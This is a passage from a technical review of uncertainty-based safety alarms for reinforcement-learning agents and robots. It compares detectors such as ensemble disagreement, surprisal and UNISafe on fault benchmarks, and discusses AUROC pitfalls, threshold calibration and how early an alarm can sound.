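Even with true pairs, the average product of errors converges slowly in a noisy state. In the changed state, two readings of 1 against a prediction of 0 give a product close to 1 immediately. At the die, the product for a single pair can range from −6.25 to 6.25, and the average over 100 pairs is typically off by about 0.29. Pairs are therefore more useful for checking a detector before deployment than as the alarm's score. An engineer can collect them in known noisy states and test whether the detector misclassifies noise as ignorance. An agent entering a state for the first time has no pair from it, and calibration on familiar states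 doesn't guarantee that the detector will be calibrated there.

### Whether an alarm needs the true split

An alarm that can only stop the agent needs a usable ranking of states, such as the one the evidential scores give. It can work without an exact figure for how much of the variance is reducible, such as 0.16 out of 0.25.

A poor estimate of the split can still give a useful ranking. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reports experiments in which mutual information was a worse estimate than total entropy of how much uncertainty would eventually disappear, but a better guide for choosing new training examples. Mucsányi and colleagues also found that performance differed between tasks. Two methods were no better than a plain network at ranking predictions by how likely they were to be wrong, but they gave much more accurate probabilities of error.

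Entangled estimates remain a problem because an epistemic score that closely follows the noise will rank noisy states near the top. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest using two unrelated scores instead of splitting one. To measure ignorance, they used the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far a picture's internal features lie from those of the training pictures. It was the best of their methods at detecting altered photographs and was unrelated to the annotators' disagreement. Its rank correlation with a plain network's uncertainty was only 0.15. However, it had been trained on alterations of the same kind and strength as those in the test, and its lead disappeared when the alterations were stronger.

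The separation matters more if the agent can respond in several ways. In an example from de Jong and colleagues, a network can't identify an object in a photograph. If the object is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the network, a human may recognise it. If something is blocking the view, the human can't help either, and the agent should take another picture. The agent can't choose between these responses using a single ranking, so it needs two scores, each responding to only one cause. To decide whether a barometer is worth its price, a designer would need an estimate of the 0.16 itself.

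Engineers in other fields still use the distinction. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, accept that the two kinds often coexist and interact, and consider accurate models of both critical for decisions. In a report on nuclear safety margins, PNNL, a US national laboratory, mentions the view that an ambiguous classification is unimportant if it doesn't affect the decision, and tests whether the study's findings hold when an uncertainty is moved from one category to the other. The designer of an alarm could do the same by reclassifying a source of error whose category is in doubt, such as a worn gripper, and checking whether this changes which states set off the alarm.

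## How the detectors compare in tests with noise and faults

Engineers can test a detector without deciding how much of the uncertainty is reducible. They usually train an agent and a detector in a simulator, break something on purpose, and measure how much the detector's scores rise. Surprise mostly does better than disagreement in these tests. But a detector that does well here can do badly in the noisy-TV experiments, and vice versa, because these tests treat noise as a fault to catch, while the noisy-TV experiments treat it as a distraction to ignore.

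### Ranking faulty steps above normal ones

The standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate across all thresholds. The area equals the chance that a random faulty step scores higher than a random normal one. Haider and colleagues reported this measure for their detector as the AUC.

The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare but can hide a serious weakness. Take the raw squared error with the earlier mix of 900 quiet steps and 100 die rolls. The changed state scores 1, which is higher than every quiet step and a third of the rolls, so the AUROC is

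0.9 + 0.1 × ⅓ = 0.933.

The detector misses the fault every time when the threshold is the 95th percentile of the normal scores. Its AUROC against the die rolls alone is 0.33, which is worse than chance.

A second measure sets the threshold to give a 95% detection rate and reports the resulting false-alarm rate. In the example, that threshold is just below 1, and the alarm fires on 6.7% of normal steps, all of them at the die.

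### A clean twin for every faulty run

Scores can also rise during a run even if nothing goes wrong. If a fault begins a third of the way through, any detector whose scores drift upwards will look better in a test that compares scores before and after that point.

Mittag and colleagues measured the drift by labelling the last two thirds of fault-free runs as faulty. A detector should score 0.5 on these labels. One that tracks how fast neighbouring trajectories separate scored 0.81, and five others, including ensemble disagreement and Haider and colleagues' probabilistic ensemble, scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

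Matched-time comparison pairs each faulty run with a clean run that starts from the same random seed, then compares their scores at the same steps after the fault. If both runs drift upwards, the drift is no longer mistaken for detection. With this comparison, the trajectory detector's average AUROC over nine faults dropped from 0.901 to 0.539, so nearly all of its apparent ability to detect faults came from drift. The probabilistic ensemble's average dropped only from 0.935 to 0.874.

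The twins are matched in time but may be in different states, because a fault can push a robot somewhere its twin never goes. A detector therefore also gets credit for detecting the consequences of the fault, which is reasonable for an alarm but doesn't show that it detected the fault itself.

### Nine faults on a lunar lander

Mittag and colleagues' benchmark, OOD-RL-Bench, uses LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with four possible actions and eight numbers describing its state. They fitted eight detectors to 30 clean runs and tested them on 20 runs with each of nine faults. Five of the faults alter the recorded sensor readings after the flight. The other four act during the flight, so they also change where the lander goes.

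| Fault | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to every sensor | time-series features | 0.999 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | time-series features | 0.998 |
| Readings shuffled in time | time-series features | 0.999 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | density estimate | 0.997 |
| Delayed readings | probabilistic ensemble | 0.697 |
| Engine command that sticks | density estimate | 0.919 |
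| Exaggerated movement | probabilistic ensemble | 0.927 |
| Exaggerated movement after one action only | probabilistic ensemble | 0.636 |
| Exaggeration that builds up gradually | probabilistic ensemble | 0.869 |

The time-series detector computes statistics such as the mean and spread over a short window of recent readings, so it easily detects added noise. The density estimate scores each state by how rare it was in the clean runs. It had no information about the engine itself, but it did well on the stuck engine because the lander soon drifted into unusual positions.

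The probabilistic ensemble had the highest average score across the nine faults, at 0.874, followed by the time-series features at 0.839. Ensemble disagreement averaged 0.720. These figures come from one trained policy in one environment, so the order could easily differ elsewhere.

The hardest fault, which benchmark designers call action-conditioned dynamics, exaggerates the lander's movement only when it fires its main engine. The low score may partly reflect the labels, because the test counts every step after the onset as faulty, including those on which the main engine is off. If the engine fired on a quarter of the steps and the others looked normal, a detector that recognised every affected step would still have an AUROC of only

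0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

A detector with a high AUROC can also raise its alarm late. The probabilistic ensemble's threshold was the highest score in a set of clean validation data, and the ensemble took an average of 272 of the 334 steps remaining after the onset to raise an alarm. It never raised one for the main-engine fault. The time-series features, which had a lower threshold, took 49 steps. For exaggerated movement, they took 27 steps and the ensemble took 297, although the features' AUROC was slightly lower (0.899 against 0.927).

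### Fifteen detectors in six environments

The same three researchers ran a larger comparison in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They used LunarLander, Acrobot (a swinging two-link arm), three simulated walking or running robots, and a small version of the video game *Breakout*. In each environment they trained ten policies and fitted every detector separately to each policy's behaviour.

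The strength of each fault was set by how much it changed the trajectories, before any detector had produced a score, so strengths could not be chosen to suit a favourite detector. This method removed many faults. Only four met the requirements in all six environments: sensor noise, readings set to zero, a sudden shift in all readings, and a stuck actuator. The main results cover these four at five strengths each.

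| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's new detector | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| Probabilistic ensemble | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Error of a single forward model | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Distance from the average clean state | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |

The new detector trains one network to predict the next state from the current one and another to predict the current state from the next. It scores each step by the difference between the two log-likelihoods. It then measures how many standard deviations this difference is from its normal value at that step of the run, and averages the result over the last 20 steps. Taking the difference was meant to cancel out the difficulty of transitions that are merely hard to predict, which were expected to be hard in both directions.

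The backward network was unnecessary. A forward-only version used the surprisal of the next state, with the same calibration and averaging, and its AUROC was 0.002 higher than the full detector's, a difference well within chance. It also raised the alarm 2.2 steps sooner and had a slightly larger area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many alarms are correct. Both of these improvements were statistically significant. The researchers recommend the forward-only version, although its results undermine the idea that gave the paper its title.

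Most of the new detector's advantage therefore seems to come from how it processes an ordinary surprise score. At the middle fault strength, averaging the score over 20 steps instead of using single steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969, a gain about as large as the new detector's overall lead over the probabilistic ensemble. The ensemble didn't use averaging, so the comparison doesn't show that its predictions were worse. Comparing each score with its normal value at that step added another 0.009, and giving the networks the action as well as the state added 0.010. In a pilot with one policy and no clean twins, the action appeared to add 0.09.

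Averaging has a cost in time. At the middle strength it increased the delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2.

The fairest comparison in the table is between the single forward model's surprise and the ensemble's disagreement, because neither had special calibration or averaging. Surprise scored 0.911 and disagreement 0.864, and surprise led in all six environments. Disagreement still did far better than chance, even though it ignores the outcome. Three of the four faults corrupt the sensor readings directly, and disagreement can rise once a corrupted reading becomes part of the models' next input.

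The scores differ more clearly for faults that leave the input looking normal. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* also reports results for faults that qualified in only some environments.

| Environment and fault | Disagreement | Single forward model | Probabilistic ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, delayed readings | 0.518 | 0.688 | 0.733 |
| LunarLander, exaggerated movement | 0.536 | 0.686 | 0.790 |
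| Acrobot, exaggerated movement | 0.587 | 0.868 | 0.948 |
| *Breakout*, exaggerated movement | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.727 |

Disagreement barely beat chance at detecting delayed readings, which are familiar readings that arrive late. Comparing the prediction with the outcome made a large difference in the first three rows. *Breakout* is an exception. Its simulated fault changes the game's picture instead of its physics, which probably produces pictures unlike any in the clean runs, and disagreement is good at finding those.

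### What the false-alarm figures leave out

On clean runs, fourteen of the fifteen detectors fired on about 5% of steps, and the other fired on 4.2%. The rates are similar mostly because the researchers set nearly all the thresholds at the 95th percentile of clean scores. These rates confirm that the thresholds carried over to new clean runs, but they don't show where the false alarms occurred. In the die example, all the false alarms came from one state.

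A false-alarm rate of 5% is also high for a detector that stops a robot, because it means 25 false alarms in a run of 500 steps. Catching 95% of the faulty steps, as in the table, would require a lower threshold in most cases. The new detector would then fire on about one clean step in eight, and ensemble disagreement on about one in three.

The delays need similar caution because part of a short delay may be luck. An alarm that fired at random on 5% of steps would sound about 20 steps after the fault on average, and the best detectors took 11 or 12. A useless detector would usually take longer than 20 steps, though, because real false alarms tend to come in clusters.

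The evidence for surprise comes from simulations run by the team that designed both the benchmark and the new detector. The faults began abruptly at scheduled times. Some were applied to the recorded readings after a run, when the policy had already acted on the original readings, so those results don't show how an agent would behave with a noisy sensor. Still, the advantage of surprise over disagreement is consistent with Haider and colleagues' earlier comparison of four scores.

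### An earlier test that used static as the fault

Before these benchmarks, Charpentier and colleagues had compared four ways of estimating uncertainty in agents that learn by Q-learning, which means predicting the total future reward of each action. They set out four requirements:

- Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains longer in one environment.
- During training, an agent that chooses actions by sampling from its epistemic uncertainty should learn faster than one that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty.
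- After training, epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments very different from the training one.
- After training, an agent that samples from its epistemic uncertainty should also cope better with altered environments.

The four methods were an ensemble, a single network with random parts switched off, an evidential network, and deep kernel learning. Deep kernel learning predicts a variance that grows with the distance between a state's internal features and a set of learned reference points. The researchers added each method to the same basic agent and trained it on LunarLander, Acrobot and CartPole, with five random starts.

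In their summary, the evidential network meets all four requirements and deep kernel learning meets only one, detecting unfamiliar environments. Deep kernel learning looks better in the experiments. It couldn't be included in the comparisons between the two kinds of sampling because it doesn't estimate aleatoric uncertainty separately, but its agents earned high rewards when they sampled from their epistemic uncertainty.

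For the detection test, Charpentier and colleagues replaced every observation with random numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, unrelated to the agent's actions. Deep kernel learning and the evidential network detected this noise very well, while the ensemble and the dropout network did poorly. Increasing the ensemble from 10 networks to 80 made little difference.

Both successful methods measure how far a state's features lie from familiar ones. This evidential network bases its amount of evidence on an estimate of how common similar features were in training, and is not the one that Meinert and colleagues criticised. The paper also proves that, under some technical assumptions, both methods become highly uncertain as inputs grow without limit, but the static in the test was not extreme in that sense.

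The researchers also distorted the environments by increasing amounts. The same two methods became more uncertain as the states became more distorted, but distorted actions were the hardest to detect. This is to be expected, because the scores are computed before the outcome.

The ensemble's poor results are hard to compare with its 0.864 in the six-environment study, because its networks here predicted future reward instead of the next state. Only the evidential network met the first requirement, that epistemic uncertainty fall during training, and predicting reward may partly explain why the ensemble did not. In CartPole, future reward grows as the agent learns to keep the pole up for longer, so the networks' predictions can move further apart in absolute terms.

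### Noise as a fault and noise as a distraction

Researchers in this field often treat noise as a fault. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sensory anomalies, which change what the agent observes, from semantic ones, which change how its surroundings behave. Its review of earlier benchmarks repeatedly lists noise among the sensory anomalies, for example in images from the video game *Pong*. The paper also mentions the objection that noise that is independent at every step is unlike many real disturbances, which persist from one step to the next.

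The opposite behaviour is desirable in noisy-TV experiments, where a good score should gradually stop responding to noise that is present throughout training. These experiments also contain no faults. They measure where an exploring agent goes, such as how much of MountainCar it covers, which doesn't show whether the score near the television would stay below an alarm threshold.

An alarm can meet both demands because one concerns new noise and the other familiar noise. Suppose the quiet sensor develops a fault that raises the standard deviation of its readings from 0.1 to 1. A good alarm should react to this fault but not to the die, even though the die's readings vary more. The table gives average scores, assuming 100 earlier visits to each state and models that predict each reading from the agent's location.

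| Score | New noise in the quiet sensor | Familiar die |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 2.9 |
| Squared error divided by the expected noise | 100 | 1 |
| Surprisal calibrated by step, die at fixed steps | 70 | 0.9 |
| Surprisal calibrated by step, die at random steps | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.0001 | 0.029 |

Disagreement passes the noisy-TV test, since its value for the die stays below the earlier threshold of 0.05. It fails the fault test because the models' only input here is the location, so they never receive the faulty readings. Dividing by the expected noise passes both tests if the network has learned the right variance for each state.

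The third and fourth rows show the calibrated forward-only detector before it averages over 20 steps. It assumes one level of noise for all states and compares each surprisal with the normal scores at the same step of a run. If the agent always rolls the die at the same steps, the normal scores for those steps are already high, and the detector works well. If the rolls come at random and make up 10% of the steps, the normal scores at every step contain the same mixture of quiet and die scores. Calibration then can't separate a roll from a fault, and the die scores three times as high as the new noise. Averaging over several steps doesn't help if the agent stays at the die for that long.

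The forward-only detector beat disagreement in the six-environment study, but it might still be the worse choice beside a noisy television, because the clean runs had no similar source of randomness. The researchers made 5% of the actions random in the environments with a fixed list of actions, and added noise to the actions and movements of the simulated robots. But they kept this noise small and didn't concentrate it in particular places. Such conditions also give little advantage to a network that predicts a separate variance for each state, which may be partly why the probabilistic ensemble barely outperformed the single forward model.

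A combined test could use much of the existing benchmark. An engineer would put a screen of static in one part of the environment, include it in the clean runs used for training, and add noise faults elsewhere. The engineer should compute the AUROC twice, once against all the clean steps and once against only those near the screen, because the two results can differ widely. In the die example, the raw squared error scored 0.93 by the first method and 0.33 by the second.

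## Whether a safety alarm should ignore randomness, and how early it can sound

An alarm should sound when a quiet sensor turns noisy, but it is less clear whether it should sound for randomness that the agent has met many times. Some designers want the alarm to report only ignorance and leave familiar randomness to the planner, the part of the agent that compares possible actions. Others argue that randomness can be dangerous however familiar it is. The choice also affects timing, because scores that measure only ignorance can warn before the agent acts, while a score that catches new noise needs a noisy reading first.

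### Leaving known risks to the planner

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a wet floor or take a detour with a penalty of 2. In training it slipped on 1% of crossings. If the penalty for a slip is 50, the expected penalty for crossing is 0.5, so the planner should cross. Next to a staircase, where the penalty for a slip is 1,000, the expected penalty is 10, so the planner should take the detour. An alarm about the wet floor would improve neither decision. The robot needs an alarm on a floor where it has no data, because there the planner's 1% is only a guess.

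Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy follow this reasoning in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their safety filter, UNISafe, overrides a robot's action if a learned world model predicts that the action will lead to a failure, or if an ensemble's predictions of the result differ too much. They argue that failing to separate noise from the model's lack of knowledge could make a filter too cautious, and could also keep it from rejecting unfamiliar situations.

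The test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| What the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and high predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% |
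| Known failures and high variance of the models' means | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Known failures and high Jensen-Rényi divergence (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% |

UNISafe had the most successes. According to the text, it also had the lowest failure rate, but the variance of the means had a slightly lower one, though it left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. Seo and colleagues call that variance "total uncertainty" and attribute the caution it produces to the inclusion of noise. By the law of total variance, however, it is the epistemic part of the total, although it does grow with the noise. The evidence against reacting to noise therefore comes mainly from the third row, where avoiding predicted noise prevented some failures, but fewer than UNISafe did, and left more attempts unfinished.

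### Randomness as the hazard

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, take the opposite view. They count a state as out-of-distribution if its outcomes are highly random, even if the agent has visited it often. They argue that the agent loses control in such states. In the extreme case, every action leads to the same spread of outcomes, so the agent's choice makes no difference. They suggest avoiding such states.

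Under this definition, an alarm sounds when the outcome is too likely to differ from the expected one, or from the most frequent one if the outcomes have no meaningful average. With a fair die, any predicted face will be wrong five times out of six, so the alarm would sound at every roll unless it were set to allow a mismatch rate of 83%.

The detector they built may not behave that way. It uses conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress the next state, given the current one, and then reconstruct it. The score is the reconstruction error. Each network receives the outcome before reconstructing it, so it could learn to reproduce all six faces accurately, and the die would then score low. Their test doesn't show whether this happens, because it compared often-visited states with little randomness to rarely visited states with a lot. Either rarity or randomness could explain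 the area under the curve, which was between 0.77 and 0.94.

Rare catastrophes are a stronger reason to worry about randomness. Suppose a route has a cost of 0 on 999 trips out of 1,000 and a cost of 1,000 on the other. Its expected cost is 1, so a planner that minimises expected cost prefers it to a detour with a cost of 2. A designer may find that unacceptable, but an alarm based on the amount of noise is a poor remedy. This route's cost has a variance of 999, while a route equally likely to have a cost of 0 or 70 has a variance of 1,225, so the alarm would rank the second route as more dangerous even though its cost never exceeds 70. The designer can address the problem directly by making the planner limit the probability of disaster.

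A planner can apply such a limit only if its model includes the disaster. If a disaster happens on 1 in 1,000 trips, an agent has a 90% chance of never having encountered it after 100 trips, and needs about 3,000 trips for a 95% chance of encountering it. Until it does, every model in an ensemble is likely to predict zero cost and no noise, so the models would not disagree and an alarm based on their disagreement would miss the agent's ignorance.

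An alarm can reasonably leave familiar randomness to the planner, then, as long as the planner takes it into account. UNISafe does so only partly. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that its safety calculation ignores aleatoric uncertainty and optimises for the expected safety violation, not the worst case. An action with familiar but random risks could therefore pass both the disagreement check and the safety calculation.

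### Noise that has newly appeared

Both sides have reason to want an alarm for noise that was absent from training. According to Hodge and colleagues, such noise can arise when a camera starts to produce blurred images, a sensor's mounting wears out and vibrates more, or rain and fog are worse than the designers planned for.

Whether noise is new to a model can depend on the sensors. If a car has a thermometer and its model was trained on icy roads, the model can learn that braking distances vary more in freezing weather, and the planner can slow the car. If the model was trained only on dry roads, the extra variation on ice is new, and the model's predicted variance will be too small.

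In the earlier example, the quiet sensor's standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 1. The squared error divided by the expected noise detects this change, but ensemble disagreement stays at 0.0001. The table also gives average results for the other scores, again with 100 visits to each state.

| Score | New noise in the quiet sensor | Familiar die |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error minus the expected noise | 0.99 | 0 |
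| Evidential epistemic uncertainty, ideal network | 0.0001 | 0.029 |
| RND on the location | near zero | near zero |
| RND on the location and reading | raised by an uncertain amount | near zero |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | −4.6 | 0 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 0.72 | 0 |

The evidential score and RND on the location don't change because they don't take the noisy readings as input. The scores that use the outcome all respond, though Learning Progress Monitoring's score is large and negative. As with other faults, the response lasts only while the engineer keeps the models fixed.

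### Before the action, after it, or after retraining

The detectors fall into three groups according to what they have to wait for.

| Earliest warning | Scores |
|---|---|
| Before acting | ensemble disagreement, evidential epistemic uncertainty, RND on the current observation |
| After one outcome | squared error, standardised residual, surprisal, Bayesian surprise |
| After retraining | learning progress |

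Averaging a score over several steps delays the warning further.

The order matters when an action can't be undone. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 trips down ramps and can't stop once it starts down one. Twenty of the ramps are unlike any in its training, and it falls on half of them. Five others are familiar but covered in ice that its camera can't detect, and it falls on all five. A fall counts as a loss of 100, and a call to a human operator counts as a loss of 1.

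Without an alarm, the robot falls 15 times, at a total cost of 1,500. A disagreement alarm that flags 90% of the unfamiliar ramps, with a 5% false-alarm rate, prevents nine falls on average. It also leads to 18 justified calls and about 49 needless ones, for a total cost of 667. The five falls on ice still happen because the models' inputs look normal and the models agree.

A standardised residual prevents none of the 15 falls, because its first abnormal reading comes when the robot is already sliding. Learning progress gives a signal even later, since the robot has to slide and then train on the result. Both signals could therefore protect only the next robot.

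The comparison changes if the robot can put its front wheels on the ramp and still back off. If the wheels slip at that point, the residual could catch all 15 cases, including the ice. A designer can therefore recover much of what a late alarm loses by making the robot test an action before committing to it, although some actions, such as dropping a glass, can't be tested first.

### What robots do when the alarm sounds

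UNISafe is designed to intervene before a mistake is imminent. During training, it treats high disagreement among its models as a failure, so its fallback policy learns to avoid states from which the robot would inevitably enter unfamiliar ones. At each step, a filter checks the main policy's proposed action, and the fallback policy takes over if that action fails. If the models also disagree too much about the fallback action, the robot halts and should ask for human help.

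The score has to measure the predicted transition, not just the predicted state, because a world model can wrongly predict that an unfamiliar action leads to a familiar state. In one example, a simulated car drove into a region missing from the training data, and the world model predicted that it would jump back to a safe place. In a related test, a filter detected 56% of the truly unsafe states when it scored only how common the predicted state was, while UNISafe detected 95%. Raising UNISafe's threshold by 0.3 reduced its detection rate to 43%, so the method depends heavily on a good threshold.

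Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses scores from held-out normal runs to limit false alarms in new runs of the same kind. In simulation, they aimed for at least 95% of normal runs to have at most 5% of their steps above the threshold. For a real robot arm playing the block-stacking game *Jenga*, they had only 30 calibration runs and relaxed these figures to 90% and 10%. The arm kept working when the target block changed colour slightly, but halted when the scene looked very different from its training images.

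*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) controls false alarms over whole runs. The robots learned from human demonstrations, and the detector learned from successful examples only. Its threshold varies during a run and is designed so that at most 5% of successful runs trigger any alarm. This is much stricter than UNISafe's target, which would allow ten alarms in a normal run of 200 steps.

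In simulation, the best of the scores that Xu and colleagues compared were RND and a new estimate of how typical an observation is. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots, where balanced accuracy is the mean of the detection rate and the share of successes left unflagged. Choosing the best score after the test inflates both figures somewhat.

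Their experiments also show why the "before acting" group can still be late. Even in familiar conditions, the policies failed in 10% of runs of one simulated task and 23% of another. Random variation in the chosen actions was one possible cause. In the first task, placing a square nut on a peg, the score jumped when the nut slipped from the gripper, so the alarm came before the next action but after the accident.

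A change of surroundings produced many more alarms. In one test, robots that had learned to wipe up spills with white or grey towels received a green one. In tests of this kind on real robots, some scores flagged nearly every run, including successful ones, when their thresholds were set under the original conditions. A green towel should set off an alarm meant to detect unfamiliarity, but if the robot still cleans up the spill, that alarm is a false prediction of failure. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these successes were so slow or jerky that they should perhaps count as failures.

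In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) use an alarm before the robot is deployed. They train several networks to predict the total future reward and measure how much the networks disagree on a small dataset from the place where the robot will work. If disagreement is above a threshold, they vary the simulator's physics more widely, retrain the policy and check again. They deploy the policy only when disagreement falls below the threshold. If it never does, they recommend stopping to examine the simulator or the data.

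To make the networks disagree outside the original simulator, Danesh and colleagues push each network's prediction away from its own training target on data from the altered simulators. This method doesn't compare the networks with one another, so they could still make similar mistakes. The check also can't detect a fault that develops after deployment.

Prashant and colleagues end the episode when their alarm sounds, and they claim to guarantee the detection rate instead of limiting false alarms. To get a detection rate of 95%, their method sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of the errors on familiar transitions, so 95% of familiar transitions exceed it on any one network. The alarm sounds only when the errors of all five networks exceed the threshold, which lowers the false-alarm rate to 77% if the errors are independent, or lower if they tend to be low at different times. They acknowledge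 that their guarantee raises the false-alarm rate. The guarantee also assumes that unfamiliar transitions produce errors at least as high as familiar ones, which calibration on familiar data can't establish.

### Newer detectors and their thresholds

*Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty in pretrained robot policies. On nine simulated tasks where the policy succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time, it reached an accuracy of 0.794, with thresholds based on 20 runs per task. Even so, its average detection time was 0.474 of the maximum episode length, or nearly halfway through.

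*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that detection times must be interpreted with care. A detector that flags every run immediately has an excellent detection time, but it is useless because it can't separate failures from successes. The paper takes the highest score in each calibration run and sets the threshold at the 0.9 quantile of those maximums. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves a limit on the chance that a successful run triggers a false alarm at any point. This guarantee matters to anyone who has to restart the robot after a false alarm.

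Small calibration sets make such limits imprecise. With 20 runs, an engineer might use the 18th-lowest maximum as the 0.9 quantile. A new normal run then has a 3 in 21 (14%) chance of exceeding it, rather than the intended 10%. Using the 19th-lowest reduces this chance to 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which sets thresholds for prediction errors and other scores, omits this kind of correction and describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

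Even an exact limit holds only on average over the runs in the calibration mix, so all the false alarms can still occur in the few runs that pass a die, as with a pooled threshold.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) compares the state the world model predicted with the one inferred from the latest observation, and uses the differences to build a set of plausible prediction errors. The safety filter then assumes the worst case within that set, so larger errors make it more cautious. Familiar noise would presumably also widen the set, so the robot would keep a greater distance from hazards when its movements were unpredictable. This is closer to planning for randomness than to raising an alarm about it.

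### Using two signals

An alarm can check an ensemble's disagreement before an action and its residual (the squared error divided by the total variance) afterwards. Suppose the thresholds are 0.05 for disagreement and 3.7 for the residual, as in the earlier examples.

The agent then continues in the quiet state, apart from occasional false alarms. It also continues at the die once the models have learned it. In the changed state, it stops after the first faulty reading. If the quiet sensor becomes noisy instead, about 85% of single readings exceed the second threshold, so the alarm will usually sound within a step or two.

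In the unseen state, the agent stops before acting if the models disagree. If they agree on a wrong prediction, it stops after one outcome when they expect little noise, but both checks may fail to fire when they expect a lot.

Either signal alone must be able to stop the agent. Requiring both would reduce false alarms, but the alarm would miss the changed state and perhaps some unseen ones.

Sounding the alarm when either signal fires raises the false-alarm rate. If each signal fires on 5% of normal steps, at least one fires on between 5% and 10% of them. The rate is 5% if they always fire together, 10% if they never do and 9.75% if they are independent. The same limits apply when false alarms are counted per run instead of per step. An engineer can guarantee a combined rate of no more than 5% by limiting each signal's rate to 2.5%.

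Halving the residual's false-alarm rate makes a clear fault only slightly harder to detect. With the earlier mix of 900 quiet steps and 100 die rolls, it raises the residual's threshold from 3.7 to about 4.8, so the quiet sensor has to be off by 0.22 instead of 0.19 to trigger the alarm. The split needn't be equal. For a robot whose actions are mostly irreversible, it might be 4% for disagreement and 1% for the residual.

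An engineer could avoid adding the rates by dividing each score by its own provisional threshold, taking the larger result, and calibrating the maximum over whole runs. This gives one limit for the combined alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* also suggests that more sophisticated combinations might detect more failures, though any combination is limited by what its component scores can detect.

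Both signals would still miss several failures, such as a sensor stuck at a plausible value in a noisy state, a slow drift, or an unfamiliar room where the robot's movements remain predictable. Hidden ice on a ramp raises the residual only after the robot has started to slide.

The features that the models use can also leave out information needed to recognize danger. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes this problem for filters that work on compressed observations. If the compression gives a safe state and an unsafe state the same description, the filter must either block the safe action along with the unsafe one or allow both, whatever its threshold.
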